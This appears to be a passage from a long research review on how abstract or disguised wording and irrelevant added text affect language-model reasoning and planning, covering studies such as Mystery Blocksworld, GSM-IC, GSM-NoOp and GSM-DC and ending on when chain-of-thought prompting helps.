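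*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) ran both on a fixed set of 600 problems with three to five blocks. The table combines its results with later ones from Kharlapenko and colleagues, who used 300 four-block problems, and from *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which ran 50 problems three times.

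| Model | Usual words | Unrelated words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 34.6% | 0.2% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 54.8% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-preview (2024) | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 92% | 18% | – |
| QwQ-32B (2025) | 96% | 33% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | – | 33.3% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 97.0% | – |

Ordinary language models up to 2024 solved almost none of the disguised puzzles. Giving them one solved example raised the best score only to 4.3%, and models older than o1 solved no problems when random strings replaced the words. The reasoning model o1-preview was the first in the series to solve a large share of the disguised problems, though it still lost about half of its accuracy. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar loss for o1-preview on a second planning domain, from 94% with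 the usual words to 52% with the disguise.

QwQ-32B got its high score with random strings under the naming in which it recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried pronounceable nonsense, renaming the four actions "flixate", "grample", "chonder" and "sprill". The model then solved 29%, slightly more than its 25% average across the 14 main namings that used real words. Meaningless words hurt performance about as much as unrelated ones, so interference from words like "attack" cannot be the only cause of the low scores.

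GPT-5.4's score is surprising next to that of o1-preview, which is from the same company and well over a year older. The scoring may explain part of the difference. La Malfa and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, compare each plan with a reference solution, and the scores it gave the same Mystery Blocksworld plans varied by 6 points between runs. A puzzle can also have several valid plans, so a correct plan may differ from the reference. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% with the same judge, so the scoring can hardly explain most of GPT-5.4's failures. The amount of reasoning may also matter, since users can adjust it in GPT-5.4. On a delivery-planning task, GPT-5.4 fell from 49.3% with the usual words to 7.3% on a set with deceptive names, while Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% on both.

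The original and disguised Blocksworld prompts also differ in format. The original prompt explains the rules in everyday English, for example that the hand must be empty before it can pick up a block. The Mystery prompt lists the facts that must be true before each action and those that become true or false after it. For the randomised version, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati used a third format. Part of each drop may therefore come from the format rather than the words.

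Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, avoid this problem. They wrote every task in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and made the abstract versions by replacing the names of actions, objects and relations with random strings. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a program that accepts any valid solution. The models had no tools. Of the 360 tasks, they solved the following numbers:

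| Model | Meaningful names | Random strings | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The best conventional planning program in the comparison solved 234 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more than that with meaningful names and slightly fewer with abstract ones. If each model's two totals came from independent samples, Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop would be about one standard error, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5's would be about four. On Blocksworld alone, the number of solved tasks fell from 34 to 31 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 21 to 12 for GPT-5 when random strings replaced meaningful names, but rose from 35 to 39 for Gemini 3 Pro.

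These results contradict the earlier finding that disguising the names makes language models fail at planning. However, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 both did much worse on some abstract or disguised tasks, so names still seem to affect some current models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning also shows that it often recognised the task behind the random strings. It identified Blocksworld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and two other domains from their structure, but never the remaining four. With the random strings, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. The equal losses suggest that recognising a domain did not protect the model.

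### Unfamiliar alphabets and changed rules

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared people and models on analogies between strings of letters. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, how should i j k l change? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

The researchers then made up new alphabets. In some they moved between 2 and 20 letters, for example by swapping b and u, and printed the new order in the prompt. In others they used symbols instead of letters. If the alphabet is % & # @ = + and % & # changes to % & @, then # @ = should change to # @ +.

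The study tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on these problems, along with 263 people recruited online, who each answered 14. On the simplest problems, people remained accurate with both kinds of new alphabet, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. On problems that combined several changes, such as reversing the string and doubling each letter, people and models both did poorly even with the normal alphabet, and the contrast between them was weaker.

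The human results show that the simple variants are not much harder in themselves. But the conditions favoured the people. Lewis and Mitchell expected the 14 problems to take 20 to 30 minutes, which left time to look up each letter in the new alphabet. The models had to complete the string immediately, with no written reasoning, and the researchers left chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models to later work. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026.

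The two kinds of alphabet also test different abilities. A reordered alphabet keeps the familiar letters but changes a rule, because b no longer comes after a. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) studied such changes, which they call counterfactual tasks, in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. One example is addition in base 9, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. The sum 45 + 38 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9. The digits are familiar but the correct answer is different, so the two sums are not a matched pair. A model that answers 83 in base 9 has followed the base-10 rule.

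Semantic abstraction replaces the terms and keeps the rules, whereas base 9 arithmetic changes the rules. A model's failure in base 9 is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an ordinary sum with unfamiliar symbols in place of digits. The symbol alphabets involve both kinds of change, because they remove familiar letters and require the model to learn a new order.

Models can understand a changed rule and still fail to apply it. Following Wu and colleagues, Lewis and Mitchell checked whether models understood a reordered alphabet by asking which letter came before or after a given one. The models usually answered correctly, so most of their difficulty was in using the new order to solve the analogies.

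A second set of problems tests the effects of unfamiliar symbols and unfamiliar layout separately. Each problem is a grid of digits with one entry missing, normally in the bottom right corner. Replacing the digits with other symbols did not substantially change the accuracy of people or models. Moving the missing entry to another position sharply lowered the models' accuracy but left people's unchanged.

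### Why abstract wording lowers accuracy

The most common explanation is that models rely on learned associations between familiar words. A model that associates "sister" and "mother" with "aunt", or "pick up" with "put down", can make progress without fully working out the stated rules. Tang and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, because replacing the words that supported the inference hurt performance, while replacing people's names did not.

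Studies of models' internal workings suggest that such associations exist alongside more general reasoning. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites 2025 research that traced which parts of a model produce its answers to syllogisms. The researchers found mechanisms that work independently of content but are entangled with the model's knowledge of the world.

Another possibility is that models do worse with abstract wording because it is rare in training data, regardless of its meaning. This would explain why "lnqgv" caused more trouble than "r1", a kind of label that is common in mathematics and computer code. It would also explain why a gap in an unusual place hurt performance more than new symbols did, and why QwQ-32B did so well with strings it seemed to have seen before. But rarity alone does not explain why replacing "Alice" with "e1" had almost no effect. It also does not easily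 explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of its accuracy on newly generated tasks full of random strings, including tasks in domains it never identified.

Meaningless names also create extra work. In the usual Blocksworld, the name "pick up" indicates what the action does. If the action is called "grample" instead, the model has to recover its conditions and effects from the prompt each time, unless it has learned them well enough. Reasoning models write much more when names are disguised. QwQ-32B's average rose from about 3,600 tokens to 16,200, and o1-preview's time per problem rose from 40 seconds to 83 with unrelated words and 111 with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used more tokens on the abstract tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, which may explain some of its failures.

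Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati told GPT-4 which disguised word stood for which Blocksworld term, but it still solved only 10% of the Mystery problems. They argue that a model able to combine steps of reasoning should have translated the problems and then done about as well as it did on ordinary Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved only 35%.

Kharlapenko and colleagues examined QwQ-32B's internal representations for signs that it was learning the new names. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which changes with the surrounding text. As the model worked on a puzzle with renamed actions, its representations of equivalent actions under different names became more alike, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. For example, "attack" in one version and "illuminate" in another both came to represent picking up a block.

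The researchers tested whether this change helped the model by taking representations from late in successful solutions and inserting them early in new ones. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 1.8 points on average across 14 namings in the conditions where the effect was statistically significant. The gain was small and the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05, so this is only modest evidence that better representations cause better answers. The model from which QwQ-32B was trained showed a similar change when it read the same text, so ordinary models may be able to learn new names this way but seldom write enough for it to happen.

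The three explanations can all be true, and the experiments so far cannot show how much each contributes to the drop in performance, because random strings remove helpful associations, look unusual and have to be tracked, all at once. The extra work of tracking them seems especially important for models that reason at length, since their results improve much more than those of ordinary models when they have room to work out what the names mean.

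### When abstraction helps

Replacing familiar words with abstract ones can improve the answer when the familiar content is misleading. Poddar and colleagues give the example that all things with an engine need oil, cars need oil, and therefore cars have engines. The conclusion is true, so it's easy to overlook that it doesn't follow. The gap is easier to see when the argument is that all vorns need teb, plims need teb, and therefore plims are vorns, because nobody already believes the conclusion.

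Whether abstraction lowers a model's average score therefore depends partly on the problems in the test. Suppose a model judges 95% of arguments correctly when belief agrees with the logic, 65% when belief conflicts with it, and 80% when the words are nonsense. If the original problems are split evenly between the first two kinds, the model also averages 80% on them, and abstraction appears to have no effect. If belief agrees with the logic in 90% of the problems, the average is 92%, and abstraction appears to lower accuracy by 12 points. If belief conflicts with the logic in all of them, abstraction raises accuracy by 15 points.

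Misleading words can interfere with planning too. QwQ-32B solved 29% of Blocksworld puzzles written with nonsense words but only 5% of those written with the gardening names. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that even adding random noise early in the model's processing could improve accuracy, perhaps because it weakened the words' usual meanings.

Some systems use abstraction deliberately. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes one in which a language model translates each syllogism into logical formulas and a separate program then determines whether the conclusion follows. How believable the conclusion is cannot affect that program, but it could still affect the translation, because the language model has to read the original words.

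## Do models answer worse when irrelevant text is added?

Models usually answer worse when irrelevant text is added, but the size of the drop depends on the text. Adding one irrelevant sentence to easy maths problems lowered a 2022 OpenAI model's accuracy by 15 to 29 percentage points, depending on the type of prompt. In 2024, adding a clause that looked relevant lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 32 points. A 2026 replication suggests that a sensible reader might have used many of these clauses to solve the problems. When the added clauses were all clearly irrelevant, accuracy fell by at most 2 points for GPT-4o and two newer models. Long additions can also lower accuracy, even when they contain nothing distracting.

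### One irrelevant sentence

Shi and colleagues used eight sentence templates for each original problem in GSM-IC, four on the problem's topic and four general ones, such as a sentence giving someone's shoe size. Most templates have a blank for a person and another for a number. For each problem, the researchers chose five relatives or neighbours of a character, five strangers, and eight numbers. Four of the numbers were roughly within a factor of ten of those in the problem, and four were well outside that range. A template with both blanks produces 80 sentences, so a problem can have up to 640 altered versions.

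To keep the added sentences irrelevant, the researchers made sure that a sentence about a relative never changed an amount the family could share, such as money. They also reworded any question that the new sentence made ambiguous. For example, one problem asks how many cherry saplings "she" has left after Kim sells some. The added sentence mentions Kim's mother, so "she" could mean either woman, and the altered version asks about Kim by name.

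The table shows the accuracy of code-davinci-002 with four kinds of prompt. Least-to-most prompting gets the model to split a problem into smaller questions and answer them in order. Program prompting gets it to write a short Python program, which a computer then runs. In the last two columns, the model's answer is the most common one among 20 sampled solutions.

| Prompt | Original | Sentence added | Sentence added, with instruction to ignore | Original, majority of 20 | Sentence added, majority of 20 |
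|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT with one worked example | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% | 96.0% | 88.1% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 44.0% | 29.0% | 30.5% | 76.0% | 64.3% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% | 99.0% | 93.4% |
| Program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% | 91.0% | 74.6% |

With one solution per problem, "Let's think step by step" had the smallest absolute drop, 15 points, but that was a third of its original accuracy. Least-to-most prompting had the smallest relative drop, 18%. With text-davinci-003, the added sentence lowered least-to-most accuracy only from 81% to 76.3%. The study did not test direct prompting.

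The choice of problems probably makes the drops look larger than they are. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. A CoT prompt solved 95% of these but only 60.3% of a broader set of GSM8K problems. The selected problems include some that a model solved by luck, and even a harmless change could turn those into failures. The study had no control version with a neutral sentence, which would have shown how often this happened.

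Comparing different kinds of added sentence avoids this issue, because each kind was added to the same original problems. With CoT prompting, code-davinci-002 solved 80.7% of the problems with an off-topic sentence and 63.1% of those with a sentence on the same topic. It solved 76.6% when the sentence was about a stranger and 68.3% when it was about someone connected with a character in the problem. The size of the number in the sentence mattered least. The model solved 74.6% when that number was very different from those in the problem and 70.2% when it was similar. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the sentence's resemblance to the problem.

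Often the model used the irrelevant number in its calculation. In one problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, which leaves $76. When the problem also mentioned that her mother's monthly rent is $10, the model subtracted the rent and answered $66 with chain-of-thought, least-to-most and program prompting.

In other cases the irrelevant sentence disrupted the reasoning even though the model did not use the sentence's number to get its answer. Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. When a sentence was added about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, as if Maria bought a bar every month. With the sentence about Claire's father, the model began its chain of thought by wrongly subtracting 6 from 20 to get 14 for Jessica's age. It then worked out, unnecessarily, that the father had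 been 42, but its final answer was still the 14 from the first step.

### What made the models less distractible

Taking the majority answer from several solutions, a method called self-consistency, helped most. It relies on correct solutions agreeing with each other more often than wrong ones do. With CoT prompting, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 22.6 points to 7.9 and made the model more robust by all four measures described earlier. With least-to-most prompting, the result depends on the measure. Self-consistency reduced the drop from 16.5 points to 5.6, but irrelevant text increased the error rate 6.6 times (from 1% to 6.6%), compared with 3.75 times (from 6% to 22.5%) without self-consistency.

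With both CoT and least-to-most prompting, at least one of the 20 solutions reached the correct answer for 99.7% of the altered problems. With 20 attempts, the model may have reached some of those answers by luck. Still, the irrelevant sentence seldom kept the model from ever finding the right answer. It mostly made wrong answers more likely. Majority voting can often correct that, but it requires generating 20 solutions instead of one.

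A simpler remedy is to add the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." Unlike filtering prompts, this does not make the model remove anything before solving the problem. It raised accuracy with CoT from 72.4% to 77.8%, which recovered about a quarter of the loss. The gains with the other prompts were between 1.5 and 3.1 points. A more general instruction to solve grade-school maths problems made no significant difference by itself, so the improvement came from mentioning irrelevant information.

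Another option is to include an irrelevant sentence in the worked example. In the original example, Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more. The new version adds that Liz has 4 peaches, and the solution ignores them. This raised accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 76.8%, or to 78.1% when combined with the instruction. Neither change clearly lowered accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems, where it stayed between 58.8% and 60.3%.

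Adding more worked examples was less reliable. Four examples raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. But on the altered problems that needed more than two steps, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.4% without the instruction and from 76.0% to 70.6% with it. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the examples. A prompt tuned on ordinary problems may therefore be a poor choice for problems that contain irrelevant text.

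They also tried the instruction on questions about football reports from a dataset called DROP. These are ordinary match reports that contain irrelevant details, which nobody added to distract a model. The instruction helped in all four combinations of model and prompt, by 1.0 to 2.6 points, but less than it helped CoT on GSM-IC.

### Clauses that look relevant

The irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC usually concern a different person from the one in the question. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made a harder test by adding irrelevant details about the things the model has to count or price. They called it GSM-NoOp because the added details require no operation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the correct answer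 is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

The NoOp problems come from a larger set, also called GSM-Symbolic, in which names and numbers change but no text is added. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They also made versions with one or two extra clauses that do affect the answer. For example, they added a further price cut after 25 minutes to a problem about the price of a phone call, then a discount for bills over $10. Every prompt included eight examples with CoT solutions.

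| Model | New names and numbers | One relevant clause added | Two relevant clauses added | One irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

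In every row, one irrelevant clause lowered the score more than two relevant ones did, even though the relevant clauses also lengthen the problem and add work. A slightly longer prompt therefore cannot explain the drop. Results for some smaller models, which the table leaves out, are less trustworthy. For example, Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version have identical scores and error margins in four columns of the published results, which looks like a copying mistake.

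Worked examples did not reliably help. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, which showed the required steps. Several models did no better, although some weaker ones improved considerably. When the examples came from other NoOp problems and showed how to ignore such clauses, Llama 3 8B did about as well as before and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. In GSM-IC, by contrast, one example with an irrelevant sentence raised scores by about 4 points. The two studies used different models and different distractors, so it is hard to tell which explains the disagreement.

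Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. They base this partly on the finding that simpler changes, to names and numbers, also lowered most models' scores. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names, which is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that replacing people's names hardly mattered.

Later analysis has weakened that part of the evidence. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued that several of the differences are not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under the assumptions of that analysis, but they reject those assumptions because they think a system would solve every version of a problem if it truly understood it and none if it did not.

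Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, then tested 20 of the open models again. Using a statistical model that allows some problems to be harder than others, they found a significant change for only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder, and controlling for this difference accounted for half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect also disappeared under all four other prompt formats they tried.

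Długosz and colleagues did not test the irrelevant clauses, so this dispute does not settle what effect those clauses have. Sampling error could not plausibly produce a 32-point drop across thousands of problems. The more serious objection is that some of the clauses may have been relevant.

### Could a reasonable reader have used the clauses?

*GSM-Symbolic* contains other NoOp problems, and some are much clearer cases of model error than others. In one, Liam buys supplies at current prices, and the irrelevant detail is that prices were 10% lower last year. He owes $291, but o1-preview mistakenly took off 10% and answered $261.90. In another, the question is how much more ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might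 well do the same, because the "if" makes the donation sound like a condition of the question.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, investigates how much such ambiguity matters. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, had not released the NoOp problems, so the replication had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones based on the published examples. Claude added a clause meant to be irrelevant to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labelled only 117 of the 945 as truly irrelevant, although Claude had been told to avoid ambiguity. Benjamin Sturgeon published the audited problems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

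One clause that passed the audit describes a discount on large orders, but the customer is buying too few items to qualify. In another, some of the boys in a group are brothers of some of the girls, which doesn't change the number of boys or girls. In a clause that failed, three of a basketball player's baskets turn out on review to be worth 2 points instead of 3. That would change his total, so a solver who ignored it could easily get the wrong answer.

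The post tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight CoT examples, as in the original study. With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in that study. With only the 117 clauses that passed the audit, it fell by between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. The post used the version of GPT-4o that was current when *GSM-Symbolic* appeared, so that model's smaller drop came from the choice of problems.

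In the audit, a language model decided which clauses were irrelevant, and it may have tended to accept clauses that language models find easy to ignore. That would shrink the measured drop even if models were distractible. When Claude Opus did the labelling, it accepted 36% of the clauses, and the two models agreed only weakly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.32). The drops were still indistinguishable from zero with this larger set, so the result depends less on one judge. But a sample of 117 problems is small. If a model solves 95% of them, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points on either side, so the audit could miss a true drop of a few points.

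*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* argues that a solver can reasonably assume a detail is there for a reason, since there would be little point in mentioning that some fruit is unusually small if it still counted. That is a fair description of ordinary conversation, but 185 is still the wrong number of kiwis. Liam's problem leaves even less room for this assumption because it states that the prices are current. Neither study tested people on the problems, so we can't tell from them how often human readers would make the same choice.

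The replication weakens the claim that NoOp reveals an inability to reason, since the same GPT-4o ignored nearly all the clauses that were clearly irrelevant. It doesn't show how much of the original drop ambiguity caused, because the original clauses may have been better or worse than Claude's. It also doesn't undermine GSM-IC, whose authors checked their sentences by hand. For example, one sentence gives the rent that Lucy's mother pays, which clearly doesn't affect the balance of Lucy's bank account.

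### Checking the path as well as the answer

Researchers can avoid arguments about a test's wording if they know exactly which facts the answer depends on. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built such a test, GSM-DC, in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* They generate each word problem from a graph, a diagram whose points are quantities and whose arrows show which quantities help to determine others.

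In the problem about Jessica and Claire, the solution follows the arrows from Claire's age in two years to her present age, and then to Jessica's age. Another arrow leads from Jessica's age to the age of Claire's father, but none leads back, so his age isn't needed for the answer. Researchers can add one such point or ten without changing the answer, which lets them vary the amount of distraction while keeping the necessary reasoning fixed.

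The graph also lets Yang and colleagues score a model's steps by comparing its written solution with the true path, so they can distinguish between kinds of error. One model might follow the path correctly but write that 18 + 6 is 25. Another might add the father's age to Claire's without any arithmetic mistake. A test that checks only the final answer would count these as the same error. It would also give full marks to a model that unnecessarily worked out the father's age before returning to the right path.

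Irrelevant facts harmed both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. In the problem about Maria's soap, a distractor led to a wrong calculation even though the model didn't use the distractor's number. The arithmetic result suggests that this was not an isolated case, so irrelevant text seems to do more than lead models to include the wrong number.

Yang and colleagues also found that training models on problems with strong distractors improved performance both on problems like those in the training set and on problems outside its range. The second result matters more, because a model could do better on familiar problems just by learning what their distractors look like. They improved results on the unfamiliar problems further by searching over possible solutions, using a second model to score each step and guide the choice of the next. However, the GSM-DC problems are artificial,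 and their explicit dependency graphs are much tidier than ordinary documents. Better scores on them may not carry over fully to text in which even a careful reader has to judge what is relevant.

### More kinds of added text

In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of prompt change, including irrelevant context, misleading additions, and context that is related to the problem but doesn't affect its solution. They made the misleading versions by appending text to the question, to see whether models followed its wording instead of the logic of the problem. Writing the related context by hand for every question would have taken too long, so they instructed a language model to add harmless details that might still steer a solver towards the wrong steps.

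That method may have produced some details that were not harmless. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a much newer model received similar instructions, and the auditors rejected most of what it wrote. Any drop from the related context could therefore partly have the same cause as the drop in the unaudited NoOp test. This objection does not apply to plainly irrelevant context.

The 13 models in the study answered considerably worse when irrelevant context was added. GPT-4o lost up to 62.5% of its accuracy, according to the news site The Decoder. Larger models did not reliably do better. Mixtral, which has 39 billion active parameters, did worst, while the smaller Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B did somewhat better. The NoOp results show a similar pattern within one family, with Gemma 2 27B losing about 58 points and the 9-billion-parameter version about 57. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect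 of size, because the models in the larger study also differ in training and design.

Llama-3.1-8B gave no response when the prompt contained irrelevant context. A score of zero is accurate in such a case, but it is weak evidence of distraction because the model never chose between relevant and irrelevant facts.

The number of steps in a problem made little difference to how much the changes lowered the models' performance. In GSM-IC, accuracy with CoT and program prompting was much lower on altered problems that needed four or more steps than on shorter ones, while accuracy with least-to-most prompting held fairly steady. These findings could both be true if longer problems are harder even without the added text, because models would then score lower on them even if the added text reduced accuracy by the same amount.

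### Is it the length or the content?

Added text might do harm because of its content or because it makes the prompt longer. With short additions, content clearly matters. The on-topic and off-topic additions in GSM-IC were both one sentence long, but their effects differed by 17.6 points. In GSM-NoOp, one irrelevant clause did more harm than two relevant ones. In Golsefid's results, plausible but irrelevant sentences disrupted GPT-4o mini at a milder level than padding did.

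When much more text is added, the length itself can affect accuracy. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, made several versions of each question in a reasoning test, varying only the amount, type and position of the padding around the information the model needed. Accuracy fell noticeably at input lengths far below the models' maximum. It fell with every version of the padding, but more with some than others.

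Both the length and the content of the padding seem to matter, because every type of padding did some damage but some types did more than others. Levy and colleagues also found that models better at predicting the next word tended to do worse on their test. A good score on next-word prediction, the usual basic measure of a language model, therefore does not mean that a model will reason well over a long prompt.

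Longer prompts can make models answer worse even when the models can find the relevant facts. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. When the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, their performance still fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the input stayed within the length their developers claimed to support. Performance dropped similarly when all the relevant information came immediately before the question, where it should have been easy to find.

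So a model can locate the necessary facts and still use them less well because the prompt is long. Comparing distractors with neutral filler of the same length therefore matters most when the added text is long. The study addresses this problem by having the model recite the relevant information before solving the problem, which turns a long task into a short one. This depends on the model correctly identifying the relevant information, so it should work best when the irrelevant text is easy to recognise.

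Recent models also perform worse when the prompt is longer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested them on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level maths problems, after adding a long input or making the problem one part of a larger task. Performance fell by 9% for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models also wrote much less reasoning for the same problems, up to 74% less on average in some conditions.

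This suggests that extra text may lower accuracy by leading the model to stop reasoning too soon, even when it doesn't confuse the model about the facts. The shorter reasoning and lower accuracy occurred together, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other. Making the model reason for its usual length despite the added text would help test whether it did.

Irrelevant text can also affect a model before it writes any reasoning. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, all the Llama models tested except the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct next word a slightly lower score when the prompt began with random tokens or a sentence on an unrelated subject. The decrease was statistically significant, but it is probably too small to explain large drops in reasoning accuracy, because the prompts asked for simple facts and a slightly lower score often leaves the answer unchanged.

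Prompts in real use often contain irrelevant text that is long and similar to the task. Lee and colleagues tested this and other kinds of irrelevant text and found performance drops of up to 80%, even in state-of-the-art models, including models trained to reason at length.

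## When does chain-of-thought prompting help, and when does it not?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting helps most with problems that take several steps of calculation or symbol manipulation. It helps much less with deciding which facts matter and how they fit together, which abstract wording and irrelevant text often make harder. In models that do not reason at length unless prompted to, CoT therefore often raises accuracy without clearly making answers more robust to such wording and text. It lowers accuracy on a few kinds of task.

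### How written steps could protect or mislead a model

Abstract wording gives a model more to keep track of. Chain-of-thought prompting lets the model write notes before it answers, while direct prompting does not. In a Blocksworld problem where "grample" means picking up a block, for example, the model can write down that grampling needs an empty hand, then record where every block is after each action. It can refer back to these notes instead of working out the meaning of "grample" again.

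When a problem contains irrelevant text, chain-of-thought prompting would help by getting the model to select the right facts. In the problem about Jessica and Claire, the model might write that Claire is 18 now and that Jessica is six years older. The facts it needs would then come right before the answer, and the mention of Claire's father would be several sentences back. But if the model works out the father's age, that number looks just like a useful intermediate result, so a distractor may do more harm when the model copies it into its reasoning than when the model only reads it.

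*Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) notes that researchers do not fully understand why chain-of-thought prompting works. It cites evidence that the method seems to help partly by bringing relevant information into the model's context, but that models struggle to explore several lines of reasoning and tend to move towards an existing bias or one introduced by the prompt. An irrelevant clause about five small kiwis, for example, suggests subtraction, so a model that starts its chain of thought by mentioning the kiwis may well subtract them.

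### Setting up a problem and calculating the answer

Whether CoT can protect a model depends on which part of solving a problem it improves. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) separately measured how well models set up a word problem, by picking out the relevant quantities and relating them in an expression, and how well they calculate the expression's value. The table shows how much CoT raised accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over Llama 3 8B and three Qwen2.5 models (7B, 14B and 32B).

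| Task | What the model reads | Correct answer | Average gain from CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 | 62.8 points |
| Calculation only | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 | 58.7 points |
| Setting up, with numbers | The same story as the whole problem | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 points |
| Setting up, with letters | Weng earns $x an hour and works for y minutes. How much does she earn? | x × (y/60) | 6.7 points |

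Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting improved models' calculation far more than their ability to set up problems. On problems that used letters, it raised setup accuracy by 11.0 and 13.2 points for the two smaller models but only 1.1 and 1.3 points for the two larger ones. The largest model set up 76.8% of these problems correctly without CoT, so it had room to improve.

The comparison may understate how much written steps help a model set up a problem. Even with direct prompting, a model that answers "12 × (50/60)" writes the expression piece by piece, and each piece can build on earlier ones, whereas a model that answers "10" has to do all the work before it writes the number.

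The result matters for irrelevant text because setting up a problem includes picking out the relevant quantities. When code-davinci-002 subtracted the mother's rent from Lucy's bank balance, its arithmetic was correct, but it had chosen the wrong numbers.

GSM8K contains no distractors, so it gives only indirect evidence about their effect. Cheng and colleagues also used SVAMP, a set of one-step problems, some with distractors. In one, Paco has salty and sweet cookies and eats some of each, and the question is how many salty ones are left. Even models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did the arithmetic in SVAMP well without CoT, often better than they set up the problems. So on short problems with distracting numbers, choosing the right numbers can be harder than the arithmetic, which leaves less for CoT to improve.

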